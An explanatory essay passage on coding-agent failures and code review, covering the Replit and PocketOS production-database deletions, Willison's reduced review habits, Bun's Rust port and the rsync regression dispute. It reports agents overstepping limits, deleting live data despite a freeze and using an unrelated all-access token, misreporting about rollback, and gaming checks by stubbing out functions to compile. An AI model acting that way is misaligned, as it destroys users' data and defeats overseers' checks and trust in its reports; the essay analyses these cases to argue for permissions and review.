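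The claim that the agent lied about the rollback is also doubtful. Masad said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation, so it may have confidently given a wrong answer. Gil says the agent deleted the database and then tried to cover this up, and SaaStr's account is similar. But by TechTarget's dates, Lemkin complained about the fake data the day before he reported the deletion.

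Reports also differ on who recovered the records. *Fast Company* credits Replit, while Gil credits Lemkin. Both could be right, since Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature.

### A conversation with access to live data

Lemkin's project falls between co-piloting and delegation. He worked through conversation, looking at the results and correcting them, much as Karpathy did with MenuGen. But in his first post about Replit for SaaStr, he wrote that Replit partly tested its own work and that he could then put the app online "all in one seamless flow". The agent could also run commands on the database between his messages.

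With an ordinary chatbot, the same mistake would have been harmless at first. Suppose the model replies with this line:

```
DELETE FROM executives;
```

When a person has to paste a command into the database themselves, they can stop, ask what it does or test it on a copy first, even if they don't understand it. An agent's harness runs the command straight away, and the user finds out afterwards. Correcting mistakes after seeing them works well for a web page, because the user can change the page again, but it is much riskier with customer records.

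Replit offered both an interactive assistant and a more autonomous agent. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Perfect Substrate for AGI, with Replit CEO Amjad Masad* reports that the agent ran on Claude 3.7 while the assistant stayed on an older model, because Masad found 3.7 harder to control one turn at a time. Although 3.7 was better at carrying out a whole goal, it was apparently worse than the older model at stopping after a small step.

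Having a person approve commands doesn't always help either. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), alexeyondata described using an agent to clean up some newly created cloud resources. The agent displayed a message that it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything set up with a tool called Terraform. He saw the message, thought it sounded logical and let the command run. It deleted the live database and servers of an online course platform.

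### Instructions and permissions

An instruction to change nothing is text in the model's prompt. It makes a delete command less likely, but if the model produces one anyway, the harness will run it. A permission works outside the model. For example, the owner of a database can give the agent an account that is allowed only to read a table:

```
GRANT SELECT ON executives TO agent;
```

If the account has no other permissions, the database refuses the delete command, whatever the prompt contained and however the agent interpreted it.

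The difference matters more the longer an agent works. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the instruction each time it acts, and it acts 1,000 times. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Lemkin had been working with the agent for more than 100 hours, so even a rare mistake had many opportunities to happen. In a hypothetical case where eleven warnings in capitals made violations ten times rarer, the chance of a violation would still be about 10 percent.

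Here is how the possible limits would have applied to his app:

| Limit | Did Lemkin have it? | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to change nothing | Yes | Failed to prevent it |
| A separate test database, with the agent locked out of the live one | No | Would have prevented it |
| Read-only access to live data | No | Would have prevented it |
| A person's approval for each destructive command | No | Would have prevented it if Lemkin had recognised the danger |
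| Backups or rollback | Yes | Allowed him to recover the data |
| Replit's documentation in the agent's prompt | No | Might have spared him the false report about recovery |

In its account, SaaStr calls the shared database the biggest problem and admits that nobody on its side had imagined that the test and live versions used the same one. With separate databases, Lemkin could have reloaded the test data if the agent had wiped it. But an agent with the passwords to both databases can still delete the live one, so separation protects live data only if the agent can't access it.

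Rollback restores an earlier state, so it can remove anything customers have added since. This matters little for a list of contacts that nobody is using yet, but a busy shop that went back three hours would lose three hours of orders unless it could recover them from somewhere else.

### What Replit changed

Masad's team began separating the databases over the weekend after Lemkin's posts. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit first released the change as a beta. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation, made restoring easier and added a mode for planning without changing anything.

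The current rules are much stricter than an instruction in a prompt. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the live one, whose data it reads through a read-only copy. If the agent adds or removes a column during development, that change reaches the live database only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user try the app on a copy of the live database, and waits for approval.

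These rules would have prevented the loss that Lemkin described, but they still leave some decisions to people who may not understand them. For instance, if the agent renames a column, Replit asks the user to confirm the rename at publication. If the user doesn't confirm, Replit treats the old column as deleted and drops its data. According to the documentation, some apps use an outside database, such as one from Supabase, instead of Replit's own. Replit's restriction presumably doesn't protect data there if the agent has the password.

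Some older apps kept sharing databases for much longer. When a user copied an app under the old system, the copy and the original connected to the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026.

In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user understood the reasons for the separation but found it "a little annoying" during active development. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database again, which would give the agent access to the live data again.

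SaaStr credits Replit for the changes but doubts that they enforce a code freeze. In planning mode, Replit's agent waits for approval before it changes files. That's useful while the user is only asking questions, but a freeze is supposed to hold until someone deliberately ends it, whichever mode the user has selected.

According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin said he wouldn't trust Replit with further projects. He soon went back to it, and after 125 days of vibe coding he reported in SaaStr that he had more than ten apps in production. He had also become more careful about access. SaaStr's *We’ve Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production* says the company keeps more than ten years of articles out of the agent's reach, so a failed experiment can't destroy them.

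### Were the safeguards built in?

Sapkota and colleagues claim that agentic systems have built-in safeguards such as isolation and automatic rollback. Replit's agent is a fair test of that claim because it ran code and tested its own work.

Replit had some safeguards. Its rollback feature existed before the incident, and it worked. Plushcap, summarising an undated Replit post, describes a sandbox that keeps the agent from accidentally erasing key files. A sandbox like this can protect the files on a computer while still letting the agent send commands to a database, because the agent needs that connection to build the app. An automatic rollback depends on a test detecting that the records are gone.

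The claim is partly true, but it is too general for anyone to judge from it whether their data is safe. They would need to know what the sandbox isolates, what the agent's account can delete, and whether rollback covers the database. In July 2025, Replit's safeguards helped Lemkin recover his data but didn't stop the agent from deleting it.

### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a login failed, and that it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

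The agent needed an API token to do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in his account. With a single request that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the volume, which held live data and the backups.

Here too, the agent had written rules, including one that prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. That rule didn't strictly cover deleting a storage volume, but the agent treated it as if it did in its confession. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives, are "advisory, not enforcing".

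On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, but its website had made the backups look unavailable.

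Unlike Lemkin, PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the agent could get outside it with a token that worked everywhere. Crane blames Railway for giving every token full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice clear. A token limited to the test environment or to managing web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

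A delay would have limited the damage. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

These accidents still happen with more capable models. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed its database. The developer had given it unrestricted access, and the backups saved only part of the data.

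## Experienced developers who stop reading the code

Restricted permissions can stop an agent from deleting a database, but they don't make its code correct. In March 2025, Simon Willison's safeguard was to read the code. His "golden rule" for production software was never to commit code that he couldn't explain to somebody else. Fourteen months later, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) reported that he had drifted away from this rule and no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production.

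In the same post, he still calls vibe coding fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people use. That is why he found the change in his own habits upsetting.

### Willison's argument and his doubts

His first reason is that agents have become reliable at routine work. If he asks Claude Code for an endpoint that runs a database query and returns the results, with tests and documentation, he is confident the code will be right.

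He also points out that engineers have always relied on code they haven't read. When he managed engineers at larger companies, another team might hand over a service for resizing images. He would read its documentation, resize a few images and start building on it, looking at the source code only if something went wrong. He has begun to treat agents the same way.

Developers also have far more code to read. Willison describes developers going from producing 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. If careful review covers 200 lines an hour (an assumed figure), reviewing a day's code used to take one hour and now takes ten.

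Willison isn't comfortable comparing his agent to another team, because a team that ships rubbish damages its reputation, while Claude Code has no reputation to lose and can't be held accountable. The comparison is also weak because somebody on the image team presumably understands the image service, but nobody understands the agent's code if Willison doesn't read it.

His other worry is what safety researchers call the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to breaking a safety rule because nothing bad has happened yet. Each time unread code turns out fine, he is more likely to trust the agent on the occasion when he shouldn't. Some arithmetic shows how little a good record proves. Suppose 3 percent of an agent's changes contain a serious fault. The chance of 100 changes in a row without one is

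0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

So 100 good changes can't quite rule out a 3 percent failure rate, which would mean about three serious faults in the next 100 changes. Even this assumes he would have noticed any earlier faults, which is doubtful for ones like the weak login secret.

Tests and documentation used to reassure him about other people's projects. Now, in half an hour, he can produce a project with 100 commits, a beautiful introduction and comprehensive tests, and he can't tell by looking whether it's any good. He would rather know that somebody has used the software every day for two weeks.

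### What other professionals do

In late 2025, nine of the 13 professional developers observed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) still carefully reviewed every change the agent made. All nine were working in areas they knew well. The researchers watched each of the 13, who had at least three years' experience, for 45 minutes and surveyed another 99 developers.

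Three others were doing unfamiliar work. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's output, and refused some of the outside packages it proposed installing, but didn't necessarily read the code. One, who was building a login system, checked it through the user interface. The code these developers left unread was probably the code they were least able to judge, although three people are too few to show a general pattern.

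In the survey, developers said they changed the agent's code about half the time, and none said agents were suited to working completely on their own. Huang and colleagues had recruited them through AI projects on GitHub, so they were probably unusually willing to trust agents. But people probably also review more carefully when a researcher is watching. The title slightly overstates the findings, since Huang and colleagues concede that experienced developers may not always read the code. The researchers expected newer tools to reduce the need for line-by-line review.

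Studies from 2026 find that developers still supervise their agents, but some don't read all the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who used coding agents that August and September. Of these, 56 percent inspected diffs, 38 percent relied on automated tests, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. The two studies used different questions and participants, so comparing them can't show how much reading declined.

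Wu and colleagues also found that 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Huang's study didn't measure this. An action such as running a command or reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. PocketOS lost its live data through such an action, and even a perfect review of the diff would not have prevented the loss.

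For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, who found agents' code difficult to review. Instead of reading it, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reviewed code strictly if it was going into production and more loosely if it was internal or experimental.

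Google's figures also suggest that people remain involved, but they don't show how much of the code people read. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review that code. At Google DeepMind, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). A person can steer by correcting the agent's plan without opening a file, so the 88 percent figure doesn't measure code review.

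### Porting Bun against a million checks

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, which was too little time for anyone to read the whole port. He was tired of crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them.

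The change added just over a million lines. At 200 lines an hour, reading them would take one person about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. Sumner estimates that writing the port by hand would have taken three engineers a year, so reading it carefully would have been nearly as much work.

He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. For each file, one copy translated the code, two reviewed the result and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the diff, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to look for faults. One reviewer noticed that code which compiled without errors would free the same memory twice.

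Bun also had an unusually good test suite. On one platform, the suite ran about 60,000 tests that made nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests had been written for the working Zig version, but they were in TypeScript, so they could also run on the Rust version. If the Zig version passed a test and the Rust version failed it, the fault was almost certainly in the port. Someone who vibe codes a new app has no old version to compare it with, and often has only tests written by the same model that wrote the code.

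Even with a good test suite, an agent needs supervision, because it can find ways around the goal. Willison (2025) had warned in *Vibe engineering* that agents "will absolutely cheat if you give them a chance". When Sumner asked Claude to get every part of Bun to compile, Claude put empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile. He changed the reviewers' instructions so that they would reject suspicious workarounds. Before merging the port, he also confirmed by hand that the tests were running and that Claude hadn't skipped any.

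All the tests passed on all six platforms, and the port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. These four got past both the tests and the reviewing agents:

| What went wrong in the port | What users saw |
|---|---|
| Rust left a necessary step out of the finished program | Live updates failed in some React projects |
| A text conversion that used to ignore a leftover byte now stopped the program | Bun crashed on certain text |
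| Claude left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048 | Very large projects hit a limit on file names |
| Bun processed colour codes after inserting package names, not before | A stray "r" appeared after a name |

The first of these is easy to miss even when reading. Simplified, the two versions looked like this:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);         // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected); // Rust
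```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig line always does both. Rust keeps a `debug_assert!` line in debug builds but removes all of it, including the step that adds the file, from the release builds that users get. A reviewer who knows Zig but not this detail of Rust would think the two lines do the same thing.

Tests can't show what happens in a project larger than any in the test suite, or whether a person will be able to maintain the code. Sumner says anyone who understood the old code can understand the new code, because the Rust closely follows the Zig. He read much of the Rust side by side with the original, and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies.

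The team then looked for faults the tests had missed. It had Claude Code's security tool review the code 11 times, and it ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and code, 100 billion times on automatically generated input. That led to about 15 proposed fixes. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026, and according to Sumner, "barely anyone noticed" the switch. Willison (2026) found evidence of the Rust version in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer.

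Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he was using one of its unreleased models, so he has an obvious interest in reporting a success. But he published the mistakes in detail, and 19 regressions is a small number for a change of this size. The port is good evidence that an expert can safely leave a lot of code unread when there is an old version to copy and a test suite this thorough. Willison (2026) calls it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which is a reason not to treat it as typical.

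### The rsync dispute

rsync had a much thinner test suite. It is a free tool that copies files between computers and transfers only what has changed, which makes it popular for backups. On 20 May 2026, its maintainer announced a release that fixed six security vulnerabilities: Tridgell (2026), in *rsync 3.4.3 released*, urged users of all earlier versions to upgrade. Some of those who did found that their backups no longer worked. According to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code*, the regressions mainly affected backups that used rsync's server mode and its options for incremental transfers.

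People noticed that many recent rsync commits credited Claude. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026) describes how a GitHub complaint with no bug report drew more than 300 comments, some threatening. Critics said that Andrew Tridgell was vibe coding a tool that people had trusted for decades.

Tridgell has 40 years' experience as a software engineer and helped create rsync. In a reply quoted by Linuxiac, he wrote that he had used Claude for the "grunt work" of converting the test suite to Python, with Codex and Gemini to cross-check it. He had designed the conversion first and "reviewed every part of it" himself. He accepted that the release had broken valid uses of rsync, but said these were uncommon and that neither the test suite nor his manual testing had covered them. He had put the security fixes first, at a time when maintainers were receiving a flood of vulnerability reports,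 many generated by AI.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The release broke some people's backups | Tridgell confirmed it and apologised |
| Claude was involved in most of the release | 28 of its 34 commits, by the count in *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* |
| The tests were inadequate | The project's own explanation |
| Tridgell didn't read the AI's code | He denies it for the test suite |
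| Claude's code caused the broken backups | Critics inferred it from the timing and the commits |

The last claim could be true, but the timing doesn't prove it. An urgent security release changes a lot of code quickly, which can cause regressions no matter who writes it. To settle the question, someone would have to trace each regression to the commit that introduced it, then check whether Claude wrote the faulty lines.

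*Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* compares bug rates instead. The release had 23 reported bugs in 34 commits:

23 / 34 × 10 ≈ 6.8 bugs per 10 commits

That is higher than 26 of the 35 earlier releases without Claude, but within the middle half of the range. The previous release, which also had some help from Claude, had a rate of only 0.8. In the analysis, the two releases were statistically indistinguishable from those without Claude.

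The comparison is weaker than it looks. It assigns most bugs to whichever release was newest when somebody reported them. Version 3.4.1, which came out before Claude's involvement, has by far the worst rate, with 102 bugs in nine commits. But it was the newest version for 468 days, so it collected reports of older faults too. Version 3.4.3 was the newest for only 19 days. Counted by time, the result looks quite different:

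102 / 468 ≈ 0.2 reports a day

23 / 19 ≈ 1.2 reports a day

This doesn't prove the critics right either, because the dispute probably led people to look for bugs and report them. Neither rate separates Claude's effect from the effect of rushing a security release.

A forum commenter, GodelNumbering, pointed to more specific evidence in a commit written with Claude that made rsync fill every new block of memory with zeros, even where this wasn't needed. That can be slow for large blocks, and a later commit reversed it. A careful reader could have spotted the problem in a few lines of diff, while a test that checked only the copied files would have passed. The commit is a plausible example of a poor change by Claude, but the problem concerns speed rather than broken backups.

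When version 3.4.4 fixed the regressions on 8 June, the rsync project (2026) attributed them on its website to insufficient test coverage and to the need to keep vulnerabilities secret before a security release, which had prevented wide testing by users. In *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes*, Tridgell (2026) apologised and invited trusted outsiders to test future security releases privately.

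The next major version, 3.5.0, fixed another 33 security issues. According to its release notes, which FreeBSD reproduces, every fix comes with a test that fails on the old code. Zhao and colleagues required the same of the security tests in their benchmark, and it's a useful rule for any test an agent writes.

rsync is therefore a poor example of what happens when nobody reads the code, since Tridgell says he did read at least the part he described. It is a better example of how reading can miss a regression. A diff shows what has changed, but it doesn't list all the ways in which people around the world have set up their backups.

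### Reading everything or reading by risk

The best argument for reading everything is that people can't reliably tell in advance which code is dangerous. Willison's own example of safe, routine work, an endpoint that runs a database query and returns the results, is a good illustration. Suppose a customer's account page needs a list of orders, and the agent writes one of these queries:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17;
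SELECT * FROM orders;
```

The upper query returns one customer's orders, and the lower one returns every customer's. As with the Lovable apps, the page can look correct with either query, and a test with a single customer would pass with both. Willison would probably specify who may see which orders, and might well test it, but the request sounds just as routine when a developer forgets to specify this.

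Reading the code also means that somebody understands the program when it fails. Tests can show that a payment didn't go through, but the person fixing the program still has to find out why. Whoever deploys the software is responsible for it, whether or not they have read the code.

The argument for reading selectively is that developers have limited attention. A developer with two hours to review 2,000 new lines can't read them all carefully. If they try, they will skim the 100 lines that control who can see customers' data as quickly as the 1,900 that arrange the page. They would do better to spend most of the two hours on the 100 lines, and rely on tests and a quick look at the page for the rest. Developers already make this kind of choice when they review production code more strictly than experiments.

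Experienced developers can stop reading some of the code only if they sort it by the harm it could do rather than by how simple the request sounds. Willison's 2025 advice on low-stakes projects implies that someone should read the orders query, because a mistake could expose private data, but that no one needs to read the code for the sidebar's padding. Developers also have to re-sort the code as the project changes, because an experiment can acquire customers, as MenuGen did.

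Two precautions would make selective reading safer. Developers can block code they consider low-risk from accessing sensitive data, so that misjudging the risk does less damage. They can also pick some of the low-risk changes at random and read them in full. If they find serious faults in 2 out of 50, they know they have been trusting the agent too much, which they would not have learned from a long run of apparently successful changes.

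Professionals with a large amount of agent-written code seem better off choosing what to read by how risky it is, provided they do read the risky parts. But recognizing that a one-line database query is risky takes expertise. A beginner is likely to choose by how complicated the code looks, and so might skip the lower query, which is the simpler of the two.
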